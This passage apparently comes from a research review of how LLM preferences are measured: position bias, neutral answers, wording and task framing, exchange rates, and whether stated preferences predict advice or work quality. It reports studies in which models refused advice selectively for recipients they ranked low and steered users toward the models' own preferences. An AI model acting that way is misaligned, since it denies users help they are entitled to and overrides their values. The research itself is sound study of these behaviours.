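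This evidence shows that order effects are compatible with real preferences, but not that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000. Suppose a model values the car at $4,000 and adds $2,000 to the value of whichever option comes first. When $3,000 comes first, it counts as $5,000 and beats the car. When the car comes first, it counts as $6,000 and beats the money. With $10,000 or $1,000 on offer, the bonus is too small to change the choice. This hypothetical model gives the same six answers as GPT-4o, yet it prefers the car to $3,000. The better predictions are also compatible with both explanations, because averaging over the two orders would cancel a position bonus and would also turn a tie-breaking habit into an even split.

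Testing more sums of money would help show whether the model is simply indifferent. In the example with the bonus, position decides the choice for every sum between $2,000 and $6,000. If a model is indifferent between the car and $2,500, and also between the car and $5,500, it must be indifferent between $2,500 and $5,500. If position decided both choices but the model always took the larger sum in a direct comparison, that would rule out simple indifference. The remaining explanations would be a bonus for position or *incomplete preferences*, in which the model does not rank the car against those sums.

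When a model's choice between two options depends on their order, a tester could also read the logits or sample at a higher temperature to check for a weak preference that its choices don't reveal. Another test would be to offer "no preference" as an answer and check whether the model chooses it for those pairs.

### Preferences that order can override

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, used temperature to look for hidden leans. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B chose between résumés for four professions and between paint colours for a child's room. The researchers sorted the options into four tiers of quality and compared options from the same tier, in both orders. They then divided pairs into three kinds:

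| Kind of pair | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Position decides | Each option wins half the time |

One test covered 12 pairs of colours, one for each model and tier. At temperature 0, the models chose by position in every pair, picking the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 50 answers in each order, eight of the 12 pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. In one case with résumés, one résumé won 1.5 times as often as the other.

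For a fragile pair, a model at temperature 0 picks its less preferred option in one of the two orders, which Yin and colleagues describe as choosing a strictly inferior option. The option is inferior judging by the model's own choices at temperature 1, since there is no correct colour for a child's room. Both colours in the pair came from the same tier. When the models compared colours from neighbouring tiers, they chose the higher-tier colour significantly more often.

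The study doesn't show how common fragile preferences are, because the researchers chose pairs of colours in which neither won consistently, which made position likely to decide them. Some of the four remaining pairs may also have been fragile. For example, if the studio's lead in the earlier example stays at 1 but the bonus for the first position rises from 2 to 5, the average at temperature 1 is only 51%, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish that from 50%.

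Still, the results are evidence against the idea that order effects always reflect indifference, at least in these small, older models. They cast less doubt on the rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly sampled at temperature 1 and used both orders, much as Yin and colleagues recommend. Order effects are most likely to mislead people who ask a model once, in one order, and act on the answer.

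#### The favoured position can change

The models in *Fragile Preferences* tended to pick the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. With colours, GPT-4o mini favoured the first position in the top two tiers and the second in the bottom two. A tester who measured its bias on good colours and used that figure to correct its choices between poor ones would make the error worse.

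This pattern is hard to explain if "always pick A" is a learned signal of indifference, because the signal would have to change with the quality of the options. Mazeika and colleagues saw a steadier pattern in larger models. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

In menus of three, a model can also favour or avoid the middle position. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini always picked the middle of three colours in the second-lowest tier. In one tier, Llama 3 8B picked the first and last colours equally often and never the middle one. Tests for a compromise effect should therefore vary the order, because otherwise a preference for the middle of the list could look like a preference for the option with intermediate attributes.

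### How often does order decide?

*Fragile Preferences* covered a few deliberately close pairs. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations of open-weight models on 5,144 situations, including workplace, personal and moral dilemmas. The models chose between responses shown in both orders at temperature 0, and 18 configurations gave enough valid answers to measure the effect of position.

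Order had a statistically significant effect in all 18 cases, raising the share of choices for option "A" in ten and lowering it in eight. That share ranged from 39% to 66%, with a median of 52%.

The median makes the problem look smaller than it is, partly because the two directions cancel out across models. They can also cancel out within a model. Let f be the share of pairs in which a model picks "A" in both orders, and g the share in which it picks "B" in both. In all other pairs, it picks the same response each time, so "A" wins once and loses once. The overall share of choices that go to "A" is then

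1/2 + (f − g)/2.

For the model at 66%, f must exceed g by about 31 percentage points, so order decided its choice in at least 31% of pairs. For a model at 52%, the minimum is 4%, but the true figure could be much higher. If the model picked "A" in both orders for 30% of pairs and "B" in both for 26%, order would decide 56% of pairs. Testers should report how often the chosen response changes after a swap, as well as the overall lean.

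Strong preferences can persist despite these effects. Chetvergov and colleagues had each model write its own answer to a situation, then choose between that answer and a prepared one, in both orders. They scored a comparison as 1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared answer both times, and 0 if the order changed its choice. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. For a model with that score, order changed the choice in at most 21% of comparisons.

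Newer models still show large order effects when the options are nearly identical. LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which models judge two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its verdict in 45% of decisive cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. A judge that answered at random would change its verdict in about half of cases, so the median result could come from random answers, position bias or both. GPT-5.4's rate is too high for random answers alone. Because the stories differed so little, these figures don't show how order affects choices with more at stake.

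### What happens when a model can answer "no preference"?

When a question forces a choice, a model that is indifferent between the options still has to pick one. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined how this affected the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using the same 11 countries. One version of the question had a four-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other added "no preference" in the middle.

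On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent values come largely from how the question is asked.

That conclusion is reasonable for the claim that GPT-4o has deeply held views about whose lives matter more. But the forced choices may still reflect a weak preference. If the model had only been breaking ties by position, asking in both orders would have given every country a score near the middle. GPT-4o's developers may also have trained it to say that it values all lives equally, and its answer on the five-point scale could reflect that training even if its choices in other settings favour some countries.

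Changing the number of lives would help distinguish these explanations. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, whereas Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers to estimate how many lives in one country were worth one in another. If GPT-4o answered "no preference" for one life against one, but always saved two people over one, it would be treating the countries equally. If it answered "no preference" even for one life against ten, it would be declining to compare them.

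#### Neutral answers across 24 models

Like GPT-4o, other models choose neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more. The pairs came from a list of 16 values that included truthfulness, privacy and justice. The models could name a value or give one of two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral.

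"Equal Preference" means a tie, but a model can answer "Depends" and still have a firm preference in every particular case. For example, someone might put privacy first when handling medical records and truthfulness first when giving evidence in court. A high rate of neutral answers therefore doesn't show that a model is indifferent.

Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether forced answers are informative. They ranked each model's values from the abstract questions, then ranked them again from its forced choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking, the two rankings became much closer for many models, apparently because many of the forced answers had added noise. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

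When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This may be because they gave too few decisive answers to produce a reliable ranking, rather than because their remaining preferences conflicted. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 95% of them leaves only six decisive comparisons.

#### Other changes of format

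Small changes to a rating scale can affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the scale or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation across 15 countries' answers to the same surveys.

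They also had models rate cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating significantly changed the average rating on three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the scale significantly changed it on five.

Ratings and choices agree to some extent. In *STONIC*, models rated each response on its own, on a six-phrase scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and separately chose between responses. In the ten configurations that passed all of the study's checks, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time. That figure counts each tied rating as half an agreement, so agreement was higher when the ratings differed.

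### Fifty ways to ask the same question

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how wording affects low-stakes choices. They had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" to get a set of 50 questions. Five models then answered each question about 200 pairs each of names, numbers and fictional cities, with every pair shown in both orders.

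All five models chose the larger of two numbers 70–79% of the time and favoured names that were popular among babies born in 2020. Several also favoured names with soft sounds, like those in the made-up word "bouba", over names with hard sounds, like those in "kiki".

The effect of order varied with the type of option as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name listed 82% of the time but the first number only 63% of the time. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position bias with names (51%) but chose the first city 39% of the time. This is further evidence that a tester can't measure a model's position bias once and apply the same correction to every test.

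Changing the wording could strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference. Commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" tended to increase Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias towards the first option. When asked "which one would you put first?", the model overwhelmingly chose the alphabetically first name. It had apparently read a question about preference as a request to sort the list.

That question also produced some of the most consistent answers in the study. Blumer and colleagues measured inconsistency as the smallest share of choices they would have to reverse to make all the choices fit one ranking. For numbers, inconsistency was 0.2% with "which one would you put first?" and about 33% with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" The first figure is so low because sorting numbers produces a perfect ranking, so a tester who picked the wording with the most consistent answers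 would be measuring the model's ability to sort.

Order effects account for some of the inconsistency in these scores. The researchers counted the choice from each order separately, so when swapping the order of two options changed a model's choice, any ranking could match only one of the two choices. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%.

These results seem to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes in much the same way when the phrasing, language, punctuation or option labels changed. The difference in subject probably explains much of the disagreement. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* were so widely spaced that the overall ranking could stay much the same even if many close choices changed, whereas a model has little reason to prefer one arbitrary number to another, so wording can affect the choice more. Wording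 also affected some models more than others. It explained at most 5% of the variation in Gemini 3 Flash's choices in any of the three subjects, but up to 20% in Claude Haiku 4.5's.

### Controls for order and format

Telling a model to ignore the order of options does not reliably prevent position bias. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which an instruction to avoid position bias increased a model's preference for the second option by over five percentage points. The instruction's effect also varied with how the options were labelled.

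A sound study needs controls in its design instead:

- **Order:** Present every pair equally often in both orders, and every menu of three in all six. Publish the results for each order and the share of choices that change.
- **Labels:** Vary the labels independently of the positions.
- **Identical options:** Include some pairs in which both options are the same, so that only position or label can affect the choice.
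- **Hidden leans:** When position decides a pair, read the logits or sample repeatedly at temperature 1 before calling the model indifferent.
- **Neutral answers:** Ask each question with and without a neutral answer. Record "equal", "depends" and refusals separately, and check whether the model gives them on the pairs that position decides.
- **Wording:** Choose several wordings before seeing any results, and test consistency within each one before combining them. Drop any wording that invites the model to sort the options.

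Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, because with so many possible formats, they could easily find one that supports the conclusion they favour.

These controls multiply the number of model calls. With two orders, four wordings, two answer formats and ten answers to each prompt, a tester needs 160 answers per pair. A list of 50 options has 1,225 pairs, so the full study would take 196,000 calls. Reading probabilities from the logits would reduce that to 19,600. A tester who can't run the full study could ask about every pair in both orders with one wording, then use the other wordings and the neutral answer only for the pairs that are close.

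## How much does the surrounding task change the choice?

Many of a language model's choices between close options change when the prompt says it is writing a Reddit post or shopping for a treat. Its broad ranking of outcomes stays mostly the same, but the rate at which it trades one outcome for another can double. Some of these changes are mistakes, but others are sensible because the new wording gives the model a reason to answer differently.

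### Wording that adds nothing and wording that adds a reason

Suppose the town official asks a model to choose between the art studio and the bike path, then edits the prompt. Rewording the question or moving a line break adds no information about the projects, so the model's choice should stay the same. If the official adds that cars have hit three cyclists this year, the model has a good reason to switch to the bike path. It is less clear whether the choice should change if the official says the answer will appear in a newsletter for local artists. The projects are as good as before, but the readers care more about the art studio.

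Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, such as saving 90 of 100 patients or losing ten, should not change the choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a test in which Jev, the typed decision model from the label experiments, chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the average probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points. Yet Jev picked the gamble in only 15 of 500 answers under the loss wording, so a tester who recorded only its choices would have seen almost no effect. In an edited version of the task, Jev never picked the gamble under either wording.

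*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that wording outcomes as gains or losses also changed the advice models gave on high-stakes decisions. Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure reduced this effect more than telling the model to compensate for the framing.

Translating the prompt can also change the choice, though it should not matter much. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided how much money a user should accept for putting up with an inconvenience. Switching the prompt from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, in some cases by a factor of about 100. Mixtral's minimum was between €1 and €10 in English, but at least €1,000 in Dutch and Chinese. The amounts did not clearly follow differences in the cost of living, which could have justified higher ones.

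### The same questions inside four writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how purpose and audience affect choices, using over 1.2 million pairwise decisions by five models. They asked each question on its own and inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. They named the task in a line above the options, and in a line below them instructed the model to carry it out and state its preference. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

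About half the decisions concerned 15 countries. In each, a model chose between two countries on one of six traits: better vibes, cooler people, more beautiful people, a more interesting culture, more democracy or higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of the five settings, for a total of 300 comparisons. The choices shifted significantly in 37% of them, while about 5% would by chance alone.

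In repeats of the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the task lines and changing the temperature each had much less effect than switching tasks.

| Change to the prompt or settings | Comparisons with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Different task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Same task, reworded | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Same task, different temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

These shares show how often a shift was detectable, not how large it was. In the same model, switching tasks moved a country by about one place out of 15 on the four subjective traits, while rewording a task moved it by about a third of a place across all six traits. The significance test also adds up changes over all 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected.

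An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues found that, on the subjective traits, every model favoured northern countries more than its own average when it had no task, and southern countries more when it wrote a video script. In Llama 3.3 70B, northern countries ranked 2.7 places higher on average without a task, but only 0.7 places higher in the video script. An audit that used only the bare question would therefore have made Llama's northern lean look stronger and more fixed than it was.

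Choices about democracy and life expectancy shifted in 31% of comparisons. These shifts are easier to call failures, at least for life expectancy, because a task such as writing for Reddit doesn't affect how long people live. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about life expectancy differed in six of the ten pairs of settings.

### How a ranking survives while exchange rates move

The other decisions concerned outcomes such as deaths averted, sums of money and wars. For these, Trhlik and colleagues measured rankings and also *exchange rates*, meaning how much of one outcome is worth as much as a given amount of another. Suppose a model has the following utilities for the town's projects, with building nothing set at zero.

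| Project | No task | School essay |
|---|---|---|
| Art studio | 9 | 9 |
| Bike path | 3 | 6 |
| Climbing wall | 1 | 1 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but a studio is worth three bike paths when the model has no task and only one and a half when it writes a school essay. If a second path is worth as much as the first, the model will choose one studio over two paths without a task, but two paths over one studio in the essay. A test that offered only single projects would miss this difference, because the model would choose the same project in both cases.

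These ratios depend on where the utility scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility, which changes no choices, would make the studio worth 19/13 as much as a path instead of 9/3. Trhlik and colleagues gave a utility of zero to the outcome in which nothing changes.

They used 50 outcomes, most of them based on those in *Utility Engineering*, and fitted Thurstone utilities separately for each setting. Rankings from two different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, and switching settings moved an outcome by an average of 2.5 places. The rankings are stable partly because the outcomes differ so widely in value, from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Among the outcomes about human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and the lowest was 0.42, for Qwen3 30B.

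The researchers calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings, then divided the largest rate by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, averaged over the models.

| Model | Country comparisons that shifted (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank between some settings | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
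| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme settings for each pair of outcomes. The typical change between two settings was a factor of 1.55. The rate at which models exchanged money for a human life changed by a factor of 1.89 between the extremes.

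Some of this variation would appear even if the task had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. If each ratio had a random error of 10%, the largest would typically be about 1.26 times the smallest, well short of 2.47. But the researchers tested rewording only on the country questions, so nobody knows how far a paraphrase would move these rates. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may be why the rate changed by a factor of more than 155 for one in 20 of Mistral's pairs. This instability affects the median much less.

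More seriously, these ratios may not be exchange rates. The list included one death averted in each region, but never three. Dividing the utilities shows how many deaths averted in one region a model would trade for one in another only if the utility of averting three deaths is three times that of averting one. Asking about different numbers of lives, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would test the exchange rates more directly.

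Reasoning had mixed effects. Without it, Qwen3 30B's median change in exchange rates was only 1.36. But Llama 3.3 70B's country choices shifted in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning, compared with 22 with it. Its answers were steadier without reasoning, which made shifts easier to detect.

Changes in rank could also affect conclusions about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

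### Shopping for a need or a treat

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) studied the effect of context when the right choice depends on the buyer. Its benchmark contains 140,000 choices between a standard product, such as a chef's knife, and a better, more expensive one. The study tested 12 models, adding a cue of about a sentence about the purchase before the question. Each type of cue had two versions, based on experiments with human shoppers.

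| Type of cue | Version meant to favour quality | Version meant to favour price |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Curiosity or a possible upgrade | Routine replacement without overpaying |
| Shop page | Staff picks and notes on quality | Products sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card or credit | Checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a small reward | An ordinary, practical purchase |
| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | Concrete trade-offs |

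Every model chose the premium product more often with the quality cues than with the price cues, and on average they chose it more than twice as often. Most of the gap came from the price cues, because the models already leaned towards the premium product without any cue.

Many of these cues give the model a good reason to change its choice. For example, a shopper who wants to replace a knife without overpaying has told the model how to choose. The payment cue is the least relevant, since the shopper keeps any unspent balance either way, and it had the smallest effect. Paying with a gift card increased premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for describing the purchase as a treat. Even the 36% increase is hard to justify if the gift card is as useful as cash.

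In the ten models whose logits the researchers could read, a higher price made a model less likely to choose the premium product and higher quality made it more likely to, whichever cue came first. Cues, like option order, had the largest effects on choices the model had been unsure about.

The models bought the better knife more often, but they did not consistently respond more to differences in quality and less to differences in price, as a shopper focused on quality should. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and in 12% both went in the opposite direction. This counts against the idea that the models had simply worked out what the shopper cared about.

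Stronger models also showed these effects. On average, the study's commercial frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, responded more to the cues than Qwen3 32B did. Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as much as the 4B version, although the two largest Qwen models responded less than the two smallest. Turning on reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models, and it increased the effect in the 8B and 14B versions. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer the user's preferences from context. If so, a more capable model could respond more because it picks up more from the context, and a larger response would not always mean worse judgment.

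Cues about other purchases also affected the choice. The researchers placed eight example questions about other products, without answers, before the real one. When all eight had quality cues, seven open-weight models chose the premium product 74% of the time, compared with 49% when all eight had price cues. If the eight questions came from one shopper, they might show a general preference for quality, but someone who was buying a treat each time may still want cheap dish soap.

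### General principles and particular cases

A model may also endorse a principle and then choose against it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then gave them specific cases in separate conversations. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the paraphrases and follows it in 50% of the cases, its deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to most of the general questions, so the researchers left it out.

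Their examples show why an average deviation is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It refused to swerve when doing so would kill two people. The principle it had agreed to doesn't cover sacrificing two lives to save five, so the refusal doesn't contradict it.

In another example, the stakes stayed the same. GPT-4.1 was told that it was Peter, who was attractive and earned $80,000, and it chose a very attractive partner earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. When it was told that it was Kate, with the same looks and income, it chose the richer partner. Its explanation mentioned compatibility but not gender. The difference might be defensible as a prediction about men and women in general, but a dating service that advised its users this way would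 be applying a stereotype.

The length of an answer can also matter. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had models from five families choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. From these choices they estimated how much weight each model gave to 301 values. The models also wrote five, ten or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most, and values that appeared earlier scored higher. The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions helped a little.

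This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds. The order of arguments in an essay depends partly on what makes the essay clear, and GPT-4o, which labeled the values in each argument, may have mislabeled some. Some models also gave inconsistent long answers when Nair and Wang repeated the same prompt, and unreliable measures can't correlate strongly. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Still, predicting the values in a model's essays from its one-word choices requires evidence that the two match, and for these small models they mostly didn't.

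### When is a different answer a failure?

A new context can justify a new answer by changing the facts or by changing whose preference the question is about. When the task is to write a video script, the model writes in the voice of the person who will deliver it, so "Which country do you prefer?" may become a question about what a video blogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what users expect. Within the same task, a tester could ask which country suits the script and which one the model would choose for itself. If only the answer about the script changes, the model has adapted its writing without changing its preference.

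The same approach works for shopping. If the prompt states the buyer's budget and how much they care about quality, the model has less to infer from a gift card, so any effect the card still has would be hard to justify. Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that models behaved differently when a prompt presented a decision as a currency exchange instead of a resource allocation. The two descriptions may suggest different customs about sharing, so a tester would need to state the goal in both versions before calling the difference a mistake.

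Unstable exchange rates are most clearly a failure when choices in both settings affect the same resources. The model that values a studio at three paths without a task, but at one and a half in a school essay, would give up two studios for four paths while writing the essay. Asked again without a task, it would give up five paths to get the two studios back. This is a money pump, because the town ends each round with the same studios and one fewer path. The same instability may do no harm in a model that only writes essays and video scripts, since it never makes these trades.

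Developers can use these measurements without settling whether preferences that depend on the task count as goals. A ranking elicited with bare questions may be a poor guide to what a model will choose when it writes news articles. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, bare questions produced the second most unusual rankings of the five settings, after Reddit, so they shouldn't be treated as an average of the others. Developers should repeat the close comparisons inside the task they plan to give the model, with its real audience and purpose.

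## Do measured preferences predict what a model does elsewhere?

A language model's ranking of outcomes predicts its recommendations much better than it predicts the quality of the model's work. Models tend to recommend donating to the recipients they prefer. But when researchers told models that good work would bring about an outcome the models had ranked highly, their work did not improve.

Suppose a model picks the art studio over the bike path in every menu, and the town official then asks it to write a grant application for each. The model had to compare the projects to choose between them, but it can write each application without comparing them. Its preference will affect its writing only if something connects how it evaluates a project to how carefully it writes. People usually work harder for outcomes they want. A language model might have learned to compare outcomes the way it learned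 to compare city populations, without any such connection. Or training might have weakened the connection by rewarding good work on every task, whatever its purpose.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman looked for a link between measured preferences and behavior elsewhere in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They had already predicted these models' held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on what went wrong in an incident, and Chinese-to-English translations.

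For each comparison, the model wrote two competition entries from the same instructions. A sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking if the first entry won, and one from the bottom third if the second won. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another to save one king cobra. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders, without seeing which outcomes the entries would fund.

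Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt could affect quality. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first version, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
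| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes gave no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort gave one in 25. The judges tied on 54% of the pairs with preferred and dispreferred outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the preferred side's win rate to about 50.6%.

The plea made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. After adjusting for length, the plea still produced deeper arguments and more fluent translations. Preferred outcomes did not reliably change any of these features.

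### What the null result rules out

Zhou and Ackerman found that pieces written after a plea for effort easily beat pieces from the ordinary prompt, so the models could have done better work. But pieces written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against pieces from that same ordinary prompt. A model may still do its best by its usual standard, and depart from that standard only when a prompt asks it to. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, even a strong plea for effort made no difference, so we can learn little from the lack of an incentive effect there.

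Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not produce an effect either. Larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to larger differences in quality, although the tenth of pairs with the largest utility differences had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. That excess came from the policy list, where the models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked low, rather than better work for ones they ranked high.

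A model might also ignore rewards it considers hypothetical. The models did not ignore everything the sponsor offered, since their writing got worse when the same kind of prompt offered a harmful outcome. But safety training could make a model respond to a harmful phrase whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. The prompts also told the model to focus solely on the topic, so a model following that instruction might have ignored an ordinary reward.

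Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preferred outcome motivates a model. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested, but they did not test the latest frontier models. They add that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That doesn't follow for every use of a model, because a model can act on a preference without trying harder.

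### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that models' preferences strongly predicted their advice. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which recipient in a pair to donate to. Rankings from the two questions were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the models tended to recommend more for those they preferred (correlations of 0.80 to 0.91).

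Asking a model which recipient it prefers is close to asking which one deserves a donation, so some agreement between the answers is unsurprising. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have invited the models to use their own preferences. A model might also answer both questions by judging which recipient has the better reputation. These explanations matter little to a user who wants advice suited to their own values and gets the model's ranking instead. Slama and colleagues say in a later summary of the study that the simulated users' priorities either matched or opposed the model's preferences, and that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences.

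The models often refused to give advice, so the researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals about the most preferred quarter of recipients, but in 51–61% of refusals about the least preferred quarter, where they more often said they had to stay neutral. Controversy could explain part of this pattern, since a controversial recipient might both rank low and prompt a refusal.

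Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes/no questions about short passages, telling them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks that required tools such as web search, but that test covered only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

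Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences on their work, or the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to affect it. If training is the cause, preferences could have more influence in a model with less of that training, or on a task where it is unclear what being helpful requires.

### Tasks a model says it wants to do

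Preferences about tasks seem to predict behaviour better than preferences about outcomes. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they told the models to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, but stopped each reply after the choice. The models were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average.

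Models also tended to do better work on tasks they rated higher, as judged by a language model. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings before the task and 0.41 for ratings afterwards. But the study compared different tasks, so the ratings may have predicted quality because they reflected what a model could do. For example, counting from one to a billion got a low rating, and no model can finish that in one reply, however motivated it is. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

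Nahum and colleagues also varied the incentive for the same task. Offering $1,000 for success raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. In four of the five models, threatening a loss of money raised performance and effort more than offering a gain, so models don't always ignore hypothetical rewards and penalties. The most reliable effect came from telling models that a task was meaningless or futile, which made their work worse. But the futility prompt included "there is no point in trying hard", which resembles an instruction to make less effort. The result therefore doesn't show that the models worked less because they wanted the outcome less.

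### Inferring costs from medical decisions

A tester can infer preferences from a model's decisions in the task that matters, rather than from unrelated menus. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). For each patient, the model estimated the probability of a particular condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

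A model's choices depend on the weight it gives each error. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule out the illness when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues used a logit model to find the losses that best explained the decisions.

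They also asked each model to state the costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decision was best under each set of costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Stated costs for the specific case | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
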